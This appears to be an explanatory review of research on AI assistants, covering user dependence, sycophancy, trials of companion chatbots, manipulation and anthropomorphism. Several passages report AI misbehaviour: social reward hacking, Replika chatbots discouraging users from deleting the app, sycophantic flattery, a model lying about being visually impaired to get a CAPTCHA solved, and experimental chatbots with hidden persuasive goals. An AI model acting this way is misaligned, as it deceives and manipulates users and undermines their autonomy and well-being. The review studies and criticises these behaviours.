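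Users depend materially on an assistant when they would lose something practical without it. A visually impaired person, for example, might turn down a public support programme because an assistant already guides them around the city, and then lose that guidance when the company discontinues the assistant. Users can also depend on an assistant emotionally. In early 2023, after Luka removed some features from its Replika companions, users said they felt they had lost a best friend. Gabriel and colleagues think developers whose products meet needs like these take on duties closer to a therapist's than to an ordinary seller's, including a duty to limit the harm if they shut the service down.

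### Protection and paternalism

An assistant that keeps warning a man about his dessert after he has told it to stop can be accused of paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own good. He is an adult, and the risk falls mainly on him. The assistant has information about only part of his life, and its developer has no special standing to decide how he should weigh pleasure against health. Medical ethicists have long raised the same objection to doctors who overrule their patients. Their usual remedy is to require consent, which is valid only if the patient is able to decide, knows the relevant facts and chooses freely.

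The case for protecting users starts from those same conditions. Someone who cannot bear to part with an assistant is not choosing freely, and someone who accepted the terms of service two years ago without reading them did not know how the product might change them. Leaving people to their own choices is also not neutral when the product helped form those choices. For example, an assistant might have learned that a user says yes to dessert at nine in the evening and begun to suggest it then.

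The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because some of the protections Gabriel and colleagues recommend restrict the company, not the user. For example, a developer that never includes the line "I missed you" doesn't overrule any user. Removing the line later is harder to defend, as Luka found, because by then some users rely on it.

The conflict is real for reminders, time limits and refusals. Gabriel and colleagues mention, as options, notifying adults after a long session and letting parents set firm time limits for children. For larger decisions they point to a model from medicine in which the doctor contributes knowledge of the treatment, the patient contributes knowledge of their own goals, and they decide together. Following this model, the diabetic man's assistant might order the dessert, mention once that it could interfere with his travel plans, and ask whether he would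 like to hear about walking again next month. That seems about right for an adult with a clear wish, but too little for a child or someone in a crisis. Gabriel and colleagues call for stricter protection of vulnerable users, but admit that they have no clear account of who these users are.

### When the assistant changes what its user wants

That argument assumes the man has wishes of his own, which an assistant either respects or overrides. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues question this in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). The conventional approach to alignment assumes that a person has stable goals and that their feedback shows how well the system meets them. In a long relationship, the system can change both the goals and the feedback. The man may come to want what the assistant tends to suggest, and he may rate it generously because he has grown fond of it.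 "Socioaffective alignment" means aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other.

Kirk and colleagues pick out three conflicts within one person, whereas the four-party view is mostly about conflicts between people. The first is between what someone wants now and what will be good for them later. The other two are about how people can keep making their own choices while the relationship shapes their preferences, and how to balance an AI's company with that of other people. For the first, they suggest an assistant could sometimes make its help a little harder to get, so that users don't lose skills they would like to keep.

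They also describe how such a relationship can go wrong. In AI safety, "reward hacking" means that a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In "social reward hacking", an AI system uses social cues to shape what its user wants or believes. This leads to longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings, but harms the user's long-term well-being. Replika's chatbots, for example, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Kirk and colleagues think the problem may be most worrying when neither the company nor the user intends it, because it is then hard to notice.

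Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of good advice, can arise from ordinary human feedback training even if nobody asks for flattery. Suppose raters compare two replies to someone who has described a quarrel with a friend. One reply tells the user that they were right, and the other asks how the friend might have felt. If raters pick the first a little more often, the reward model learns that agreement predicts approval, and training then makes agreement more common. This happens even where agreement is a mistake, because the reward model scores the reply without any information about how the friendship turned out.

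Experiments suggest that people approve of sycophantic replies even when those replies serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who used a sycophantic model were less willing to repair a conflict, possibly in part because its replies were less likely to mention the other person. Yet they rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

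In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

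Early ratings also exaggerate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model so that it either sought or avoided a relationship with its user. After the first conversation, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer could therefore learn more from ratings collected after several weeks, although the assistant would already have influenced the people giving them.

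### What the trials found

If harm depends on the alternative, the most useful evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots or to something else. Several such experiments appeared in 2025 and 2026. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied ChatGPT users in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested Replika. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, describes the university's trial with first-year students. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), including Gabriel and Manzini, who led the 2024 report, tested in *Tailored to you* whether it matters that a chatbot has personal details about its user.

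| Trial | People | Length | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Used ChatGPT by text or with one of two voice styles, on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks | Talked to a chatbot that sought or avoided a relationship, to varying degrees |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 | 21 days | Chatted with Replika or played word games |
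| UBC | 296 | Two weeks | Chatted with a supportive chatbot, texted a fellow student or wrote one sentence a day in a journal |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Three weeks | Discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five days | Discussed relationships with a chatbot that had their survey answers, a memory of earlier sessions or neither |

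The chatbots in all six trials only talked and did not do tasks such as booking travel or managing calendars, so the trials have little bearing on material dependence. Some of the trials also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

**Loneliness and well-being.** Fang and colleagues found that over the four weeks loneliness fell very slightly (a coefficient of −0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4) and people socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The Replika trial did have a group without a chatbot, and it found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

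The British Columbia trial provides the best evidence on how a chatbot compares with the alternatives. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal on loneliness, though it did more to ease bad moods. So a chatbot may do a student a little good if the alternative is an evening alone, but a student who uses it instead of talking to a classmate misses out on the reduction in loneliness. The researchers warn that students have plenty of people to talk to, and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

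Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. This suggests that people following an assistant's advice is not a reliable sign that it benefits them.

Flourish, an app designed for mental health, did slightly better. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), its users became calmer and avoided a decline in well-being that the control group experienced. Both effects were tiny (standardised coefficients of 0.04), and the app did not make people feel more vigorous.

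Fang and colleagues also measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. Most people scored near the bottom of both scales. After adjusting for their starting levels, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), less sociable (−0.05), more dependent (0.10) and with more problematic use (0.04).

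People chose how long to talk, so random assignment does not rule out other explanations for this result. Someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more. The preregistered questions in the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about voice and topic, not time spent. Topic conditions were randomly assigned. Compared with people who chose their own topics, those assigned personal ones ended up slightly lonelier (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06).

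*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period, about a year, and links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. It surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion service, rather than running an experiment. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey. The analysis adjusts statistically for the dropout, but it cannot rule out that people turned to the chatbot because their social lives were already shrinking.

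The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the best evidence on emotional dependence because it randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot. Those given a relationship-seeking chatbot felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, also by about 6 points. The sadness grew over the month, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined. The trial found no measurable benefit to emotional health, where the two kinds of chatbot differed by 0.00 standard deviations, or to social health, where the difference of 0.04 was within the range of chance.

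In 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also about emotional matters. They call these figures the "number needed to harm", though "harm" is a little strong for a pattern they did not link to worse health. Still, an assistant that makes people want it more while they enjoy it less, and has no other benefit, is hard to defend under any of the three theories of well-being.

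Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether an agreeable assistant makes human company disappointing. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference was small, a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. They saw no drop in the time people spent with others, but users of the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The conversations covered topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship, so everyday use might have less effect.

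Akbulut and colleagues found that personal information did not strengthen the bond, contrary to what the 2024 report's emphasis on memory and personalisation would suggest. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session (by 0.19 standard deviations), whether or not it had personal information about them. A developer that switches off memory to prevent attachment may therefore achieve little if people still come back every day.

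By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Two of the three groups had also become less comfortable asking people. The third group, whose chatbot used survey answers, had not, perhaps because a system that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show that the conversations caused the decline.

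## Telling acceptable persuasion from manipulation

People who prefer asking a chatbot for advice to asking a friend give it many chances to influence them, which can be good, since sound advice is also a form of influence. The 2024 report's chapter *Influence* (El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes five forms of influence and six considerations that help to decide whether a given attempt is acceptable. A reviewer can use these to work out first what the assistant did, then what the circumstances were, and finally what made the user likely to go along with it.

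### Five forms of influence

| Form | What the influencer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives someone reasons | An assistant explains that exercise is good for the heart |
| Manipulation | Bypasses someone's reasoning or exploits its weak points | A fitness assistant keeps quiet about the risks of overtraining and tells a user to "keep working out to make sure you're date ready" |
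| Deception | Tries to make someone believe something false | A model pretends to be a visually impaired person so that a human will solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites |
| Coercion | Leaves someone no acceptable alternative | A system threatens to release private material unless its target pays |
| Exploitation | Takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances | An online casino identifies likely addicts from their betting and offers them a "free bet" when their cursor moves towards the exit |

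Rational persuasion is usually acceptable because it respects a person's ability to decide for themselves, though it can still do harm. It has to involve real reasons. Someone who says "let's go to the beach, the weather is nice" when it is raining has offered only the appearance of a reason.

Manipulation can happen without anyone intending it. The developer of the fitness assistant may have asked only for more engagement, and the system may have learned that playing on users' body image increases it. Deception raises a similar problem. Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, but El-Sayed and colleagues doubt that assistants can literally intend to mislead anyone. Even so, an assistant built to please its user may say things that make it seem more helpful than it is.

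Exploitation differs from the others in that the victim can benefit from it. If a traveller with plenty of water charges a high price to someone dying of thirst in the desert, both are better off after the sale, but the seller has taken unfair advantage. A developer therefore can't answer a charge of exploitation just by showing that its users benefited.

The categories overlap, and philosophers disagree about whether deception is a type of manipulation or the other way round. This disagreement makes little difference to most reviews, which depend on whether the assistant gave the user honest reasons or relied on something else.

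### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give a well-known definition of manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weak points in how someone makes decisions. Michael Klenk, one of the chapter's authors, had already argued in a 2022 paper that some manipulation is not covert. The paper's title describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless". For example, a person can see what a guilt trip is meant to do and give in anyway. The chapter compromises by saying that manipulation is often hidden but doesn't have to be, and that hidden influence is not always manipulation.

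The choice of definition affects what would count as a remedy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and tests an interface that exposes the tactics as they happen. This makes sense for an assistant that secretly earns commission, but it may do less about the "date ready" message, which is already in plain view and could hurt just as much if the interface labelled it. A reviewer who looks only for hidden tactics will miss one of the two kinds of influence that the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes. The first bypasses reason without people noticing, while the second, which the reviewer would miss, counters reason by stirring up emotions people are aware of.

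Hidden influence can also be fairly benign. On some German motorways, painted lines get closer together before a dangerous stretch, which makes drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down. Few could say why they braked, but most would presumably approve of the lines.

### Six questions to ask

El-Sayed and colleagues judge influence by whether it harms people, whether it interferes with their ability to reflect and decide, and whether it treats them as having worth of their own. Their six considerations can be put as questions:

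1. What is the intent? Malice is the clearest warning sign, but indifference also counts, as when a company influences people only to increase its revenue.
2. Does the attempt succeed? If it does, it can cause actual harm and leave people with fewer options. Often nobody can tell, because beliefs have many causes, so a good chance of success may be enough to justify concern.
3. How hidden is it, and could the user reasonably be expected to know? Awareness comes in degrees. Users may know that an assistant is influencing them without knowing how.
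4. Is there a threat, and who has more power? A threat can be implied, and it is worse when the person making it is much stronger. People may also give way without any threat, simply to stay in favour with someone they depend on.
5. Who gains and who loses? This includes people outside the conversation. The same person can also gain money and lose some control over their own life.
6. What does the relationship lead people to expect? Most people accept sales talk in an advertisement, but would object to it from a friend or a therapist.

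The chapter has no rule for combining the answers, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same conversation. They would also need different evidence for different questions, because a transcript will usually show a threat but not what the developer trained the assistant to do or who pays the company.

### What makes people go along with an assistant

Much of the chapter's account of how assistants influence people comes from research on human speakers, and in 2024 applying that research to AI was partly conjecture. People are more likely to believe speakers who seem trustworthy and to defer to those who seem knowledgeable. They may overestimate an assistant's knowledge because it can write fluently about almost anything. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest marking which parts of an answer came from a web search and making claims easy to check against other sources.

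Personalisation may add to this trust. As users reveal more about themselves, the assistant's answers fit them better and it seems more reliable. Limiting its memory would weaken this effect but also make the assistant less useful.

An assistant can also exploit a user's vulnerability, such as anxiety, low self-esteem or lack of money. The chapter suggests protections including age checks, a default "safe mode" that avoids high-risk topics, reminders to take a break, and monitoring for signs of distress. It doesn't discuss a drawback of monitoring, which is that a company has to identify anxious users to protect them, and this requires the same kind of information that the casino in the example needs.

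Disclosing an assistant's goals helps only if the disclosure is complete. A fitness assistant could truthfully say it is trying to improve its user's health without mentioning that it is also trying to keep them in the app. El-Sayed and colleagues propose training assistants to say when and how they are trying to influence someone.

### A borderline case: whether to take a job

Suppose a company 300 kilometres away offers a nurse a job with a higher salary. She asks the AI assistant she has used for a year whether to accept. It urges her to refuse: "Your mother would be on her own. You told me in March how guilty you felt about not visiting."

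This is partly rational persuasion, because her mother's situation is a good reason to hesitate. It also appeals to guilt and uses something she confided.

A reader can't tell the intent from the transcript. The developer may have trained the assistant to be helpful. It may instead have trained the assistant to maximise use, and then the assistant might have learned to favour whatever keeps her routine unchanged. A reviewer could rerun the conversation with the new job near her mother and the current one far away. If the assistant then stops mentioning her mother, it was probably looking for arguments against the move.

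It would be hard to prove that the advice succeeded, because she may have had several reasons to refuse. But the chance of success is not small. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, most people who discussed a personal matter with the chatbot said they had followed its advice.

She knows that the assistant is advising her, so its influence is not hidden in any simple sense. But she may not know that it left out the offer letter's provision for working from home two days a week. The assistant does not threaten her, although "you need to decide tonight" would be false pressure if the offer stayed open until Friday.

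If the nurse refuses the job, her mother may benefit, but the nurse loses the extra pay. If the assistant had urged her to accept, a reviewer would want to know whether the employer pays the developer for each recruit. The relationship also matters, since her sister could reasonably bring up their mother in this way but a careers adviser probably could not. It is unclear whether an assistant she has used daily for a year is more like the sister or the adviser.

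Persuading someone about a career may be objectionable even if the assistant gives only good reasons. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls a choice transformative if people can't know what the result will be like until they have chosen, and the choice changes what they value. Examples include choosing a career and becoming a parent. Akhlaghi (2023) argues that rational persuasion about such a choice can respect someone as a reasoner but still fail to respect their "revelatory autonomy", the right to learn who they will become by making their own choice.

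Taken strictly, this would rule out a lot of ordinary advice between friends, who often ask each other about jobs and still seem to make the decision themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues conclude only that it may affect what advice an assistant can give, how it can present that advice, and whether the user has to ask first. The nurse did ask, so the assistant may recommend an answer and explain why. It should mention her mother as one consideration, along with the days at home, and stop once she has decided. In its actual reply, the assistant went too far because it used her guilt to pressure her and left out a fact that would have eased that guilt.

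### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

If the nurse stays and is glad she did, it is less obvious what was wrong with the reply. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues address this in a companion paper, also from April 2024, titled *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They separate *outcome harm*, which comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, from *process harm*, which comes from manipulation itself because it damages the person's ability to decide.

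Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but its outcome can still be harmful. For instance, an assistant might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation involves process harm even when the outcome is good, as it was for the nurse.

The paper defines an output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It must also do this in a way likely to undermine the person's decision-making. The definition does not mention secrecy or intent, so a reviewer can apply it to a transcript without knowing the developer's motives.

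El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary between people. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can check an assistant's methods more easily than its outcomes, and people agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are bad. Another reason for the focus is that technology companies had paid less attention to process. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect that manipulated people will tend to make worse choices, so preventing process harm should prevent many outcome harms.

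The paper ranks persuasive mechanisms by their risk of process harm. Deception and openly manipulative strategies such as fearmongering rank highest. Human-like design, building rapport and altering how choices are presented are in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest because an assistant can tailor its argument to someone and still give them a real reason. For example, it can tell a hurried traveller that the train is faster and an environmentalist that it pollutes less. But personalisation also makes other methods more effective, as when an assistant uses fear on someone it knows to be anxious. The paper calls its ranking inexact, and personalisation's low rank is not a reason for developers to ignore it.

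It is less clear whether a failed attempt does any harm. If the nurse laughs at the guilt trip and takes the job, it hasn't impaired her reasoning. Perhaps the better objection is that the assistant treated her disrespectfully. The two kinds of persuasion are also hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. A fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session.

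Other standards put more weight on outcomes. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and Google's safety framework bases its manipulation threshold on outcome harm. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which explains Google DeepMind's research to the public, defines harmful manipulation as tricking people "into making harmful choices", which would exclude the case of the nurse who is glad she stayed.

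### Google DeepMind's experiments

Google DeepMind has since tested its models on people. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study in which 610 people in the UK either read flashcards or talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than the older model but was not significantly more effective. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements, and either read one-sided cards or talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal. Some chatbots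 had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the rest had instructions not to deceive anyone. The table shows how many of those who began on the opposite side changed their minds.

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

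In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the chatbots told to manipulate contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% of replies from the other chatbots. These rates are approximate because an AI model counted the cues, and it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of deliberately difficult cases. Across three topics and four measures of belief and behaviour, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference in just three of twelve comparisons, all of which measured beliefs rather than actions.

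The results support the chapter's general concern by showing that an assistant with a goal its user doesn't know about can change people's minds, and sometimes what they do. About 60% of those who discussed investments with a chatbot staked a bonus on their choice, compared with 52% of those who read cards. There is much less evidence that manipulation was responsible, because the studies count every change of mind in the intended direction, including those produced by a good argument. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on the user's sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, but they give little support to the chapter's idea that emotional pressure is an effective way to influence people. Akbulut and colleagues didn't measure the quality of anyone's decision, so the results don't show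 whether manipulated people choose worse.

The experiments did not isolate trust, perceived knowledge, personalisation or vulnerability. Participants rated the supplement chatbot as the least knowledgeable, and it was also the least effective, which is consistent with the chapter's account. But the cards about supplements were unusually persuasive, which could explain the result equally well. Earlier findings on personalisation conflict. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that tailoring had only small effects and that the amount of factual information mattered more.

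Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so findings from one country may not hold in another. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. None of the participants had used the chatbot for a long time or confided in it about their personal lives. King says the team will next study audio, video and agents.

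## Deciding how human an assistant should seem

People confide more readily in something that seems human, and what they confide gives an assistant more ways to influence them. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. People do this with rivers, animals and brands, and some Roomba owners have cleaned the floor themselves so that their robot vacuum could rest. Gabriel and colleagues devote a chapter of the 2024 report to anthropomorphism because an assistant that converses fluently encourages it much more strongly.

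*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) usefully separates what a system does from how people perceive it. The developer controls only what the system does. For example, a system's claim to have feelings is an anthropomorphic cue that may convince one user but not another.

### Why people do it

The report draws largely on the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo to explain why people see assistants as human. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to explain how unfamiliar things behave. The wish to make sense of the world and the wish for company both strengthen this habit. In one experiment, people who had been thinking about their own loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as more human. The users most inclined to see a person in an assistant may therefore be the ones most likely to grow attached to it.

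People respond socially to computers largely involuntarily. In experiments that Clifford Nass and colleagues published in 1994, people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. So a notice that says "this is an AI" corrects a false belief but may not stop someone from reacting as if to a person. Later research suggests that people adjust how socially they behave to the cues in front of them, which gives designers more control than the early experiments implied.

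### The cues

Gabriel and colleagues list nineteen cues in three groups. These are the ones that matter most for a conversational assistant:

| Group | Cue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant says about itself | First-person pronouns | "I'm available to help you anytime" |
| | Claimed feelings | "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" |
| | Claimed history | "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger" |
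| | Claimed body | "I haven't eaten or slept since yesterday" |
| What it says about the user | Claimed relationship | "You're my best friend" |
| | Claimed dependence | "I feel lonely when you're not around" |
| How it looks or sounds | Name | Alexa |
| | Voice | The realistic speech of Siri or Google Assistant |

Designers choose an assistant's name, voice or "typing" icon, but the assistant may also claim to have feelings or a personal history without anyone intending it, because language models learn from text that people wrote about their own lives. One analysis found that a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained remarks that would be anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as saying that a film made the speaker cry. Developers who don't want such remarks have to train the assistant not to make them.

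The listed cues differ in strength, and a cue's inclusion doesn't mean it is harmful. Remembering facts about the user is on the list, but in the Google DeepMind trial of personalised chatbots, people felt no closer to a chatbot that had personal information about them. Voice seems to matter more. Studies of earlier voice assistants found that people placed more emotional trust in a realistic voice than in a synthetic one, and applied gender stereotypes to assistants with female-sounding voices.

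### From cue to belief to harm

There is fairly direct evidence that cues change beliefs. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites an experiment in which people judged a system more conscious when it expressed its own emotions or reflected on its own thinking. It also cites a survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in which most participants gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious, and frequent users gave it more. The survey can't show whether use encourages the belief or the belief encourages use. More uncomfortably, the experiment implies that a developer can change what users believe about a system's inner life just by rewriting its sentences.

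In the 2024 report, harm then arises through trust and emotional attachment. Suppose a man uses an assistant to organise his divorce paperwork, and it tells him, "I'm so sorry, I know how much this hurts." He begins to treat it as someone who cares about him.

The first risk is to his privacy. He tells the assistant about an affair that he would otherwise mention only to a close friend, and a sympathetic reply leads him to say more. But the company that runs the assistant may store the conversation. He may not be able to take the information back, and it could resurface if the company trains a later model on it.

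His autonomy is also at risk. If the assistant suggests that he settle for less time with his children, he may defer to it as he would to a trusted friend. Gabriel and colleagues think such deference undermines a person's autonomy even if neither the assistant nor its developer meant to steer them.

Attachment can also harm users even when the assistant gives no bad advice. Some Replika users have felt guilty when they could not meet the needs their chatbot claimed to have, and Gabriel and colleagues worry that such users will keep checking on it and neglect their own lives. Others may feel betrayed when a companion that has seemed devoted to them suddenly produces nonsense.

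These later steps have weaker support than the first. Much of the evidence on trust and disclosure comes from interviews and surveys with people who had chosen to use companion chatbots or voice assistants. There is also contrary evidence that human-like robots in healthcare can make patients feel ashamed and so less willing to share important information. After the report, Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking chatbots provided stronger evidence on attachment.

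*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) is a conference version of the chapter by the same five authors. They concede that the effects of human-like AI are "often benign" and call its long-term social risks hypothetical. They ask developers to justify each human-like feature by weighing its benefits against the likelihood and severity of harm. But they don't settle whether harms should count for more than benefits, or whether developers should rule out any feature that could do severe harm, however useful it is. The list of concerns has since grown, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of recent work, includes 21, from false beliefs about what a system can do to effects on institutions.

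### The minimum rules

The report's firmest advice on self-presentation appears in its concluding chapter, where Gabriel and colleagues set out three rules "at a minimum":

1. An assistant should "always self-identify as AI and not masquerade as human".
2. It "should not profess to have thoughts and feelings".
3. It should not pretend to have a personal history or a body, except in "very specific situations" where someone has requested that persona "with a justifiable goal in mind".

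Four of the rules for Sparrow, DeepMind's 2022 chatbot, addressed much the same issues. The first rule is based on the idea that people can't decide freely how to treat an adviser if they are mistaken about what it is. Gabriel and colleagues report near-consensus on this. They also cite an experiment in which labelling health messages as AI-generated made people less willing to endorse them. They count this as protection against undue persuasion, though a label could equally put people off sound advice.

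The other two rules are stricter than the anthropomorphism chapter, which leaves the acceptable degree of human-likeness to case-by-case judgement. The concluding chapter bans assistants outright from claiming to have feelings. As written, the exception for requested personas covers only a claimed history or body. On a strict reading, an assistant may play a retired sailor who grew up in Lisbon but may not have him say that he misses the sea. Gabriel and colleagues probably did not intend this, and a developer who adopts the rules would have to decide whether a persona may express feelings.

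The second rule is also hard to apply to ordinary speech. "I think the 9.40 train is better" literally claims that the assistant has a thought, but most people would hear it as a recommendation. The report's chapter on influence suggests limiting phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", as one of several options that have their own drawbacks. An assistant that tells the man getting divorced "I know how much this hurts" breaks the rule. It could instead say "That sounds hard. Shall we take the forms one at a time?", which follows the rule and is nearly as kind.

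An assistant can follow all three rules and still have a human name, a realistic voice and a friendly manner. Gabriel and colleagues give softer advice on these features, saying that developers "may consider" restricting first-person language, avoiding human-like images and adding reminders that the assistant is not a person.

### What warmth is good for

The researchers leave room for some human-likeness because they think warm assistants could do some good. A human-like assistant could offer emotional support or encouragement, if effective safeguards protect users' choices and consent. A friendly teaching assistant might motivate students to work together and persist with a subject. Studies have found that human-like features make people like and trust robots more. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* adds that such behaviour can make a system feel more natural, personal and engaging, although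 engagement benefits the company as much as the user.

Most of these benefits are still hypothetical. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots found no measurable gain in emotional health. The likely benefits also don't depend on the claims that the minimum rules forbid. For example, an AI tutor can tell a pupil that the second line of a proof is nearly right without claiming to be proud of her.

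### Measuring human-like behaviour

Rules like these are of little use unless someone can check whether an assistant follows them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* noted in 2024 that hardly any methods existed for evaluating human-like behaviour in AI. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) set out to supply one in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and three had co-written the 2024 report's chapter on anthropomorphism.

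They count 14 behaviours in four categories. Three categories concern what a model says about itself: claims to be a person (including the use of "I"), claims to have a body, and expressions of internal states such as emotions. The fourth is relationship-building, which includes empathy and validation (affirming what the user feels or thinks).

The test replaces the human user with a second language model:

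1. The researchers wrote 120 casual questions that might draw out human-like answers, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?"
2. They used a model to adapt each question to eight everyday scenarios, two each for friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. This gave 960 opening messages.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing the user, sent each opening message to the model under test and continued the conversation for five turns. Every model therefore produced 4,800 replies.
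4. Three other models judged whether each reply showed each behaviour. Every judge rated it three times and kept its most common answer, and a behaviour counted as present if two of the three judges agreed. A simple program counted first-person pronouns.

The judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. People who read a sample of the conversations rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the assistants 3.47.

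Ibrahim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all released in 2024 and since overtaken by newer models. The four behaved similarly. Relationship-building was the most common category of human-like behaviour, followed by first-person pronouns. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching, where users are also more likely to be looking for support.

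Testing only the first reply would have missed much of the human-like behaviour. Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared in the second turn or later in at least half of the conversations that contained them. Human-like replies also tended to follow one another, especially after a model had mentioned feelings or a body. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such a remark may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation. Another possible explanation is that some topics invite these remarks in every turn, since a user who asks about childhood once will often ask again.

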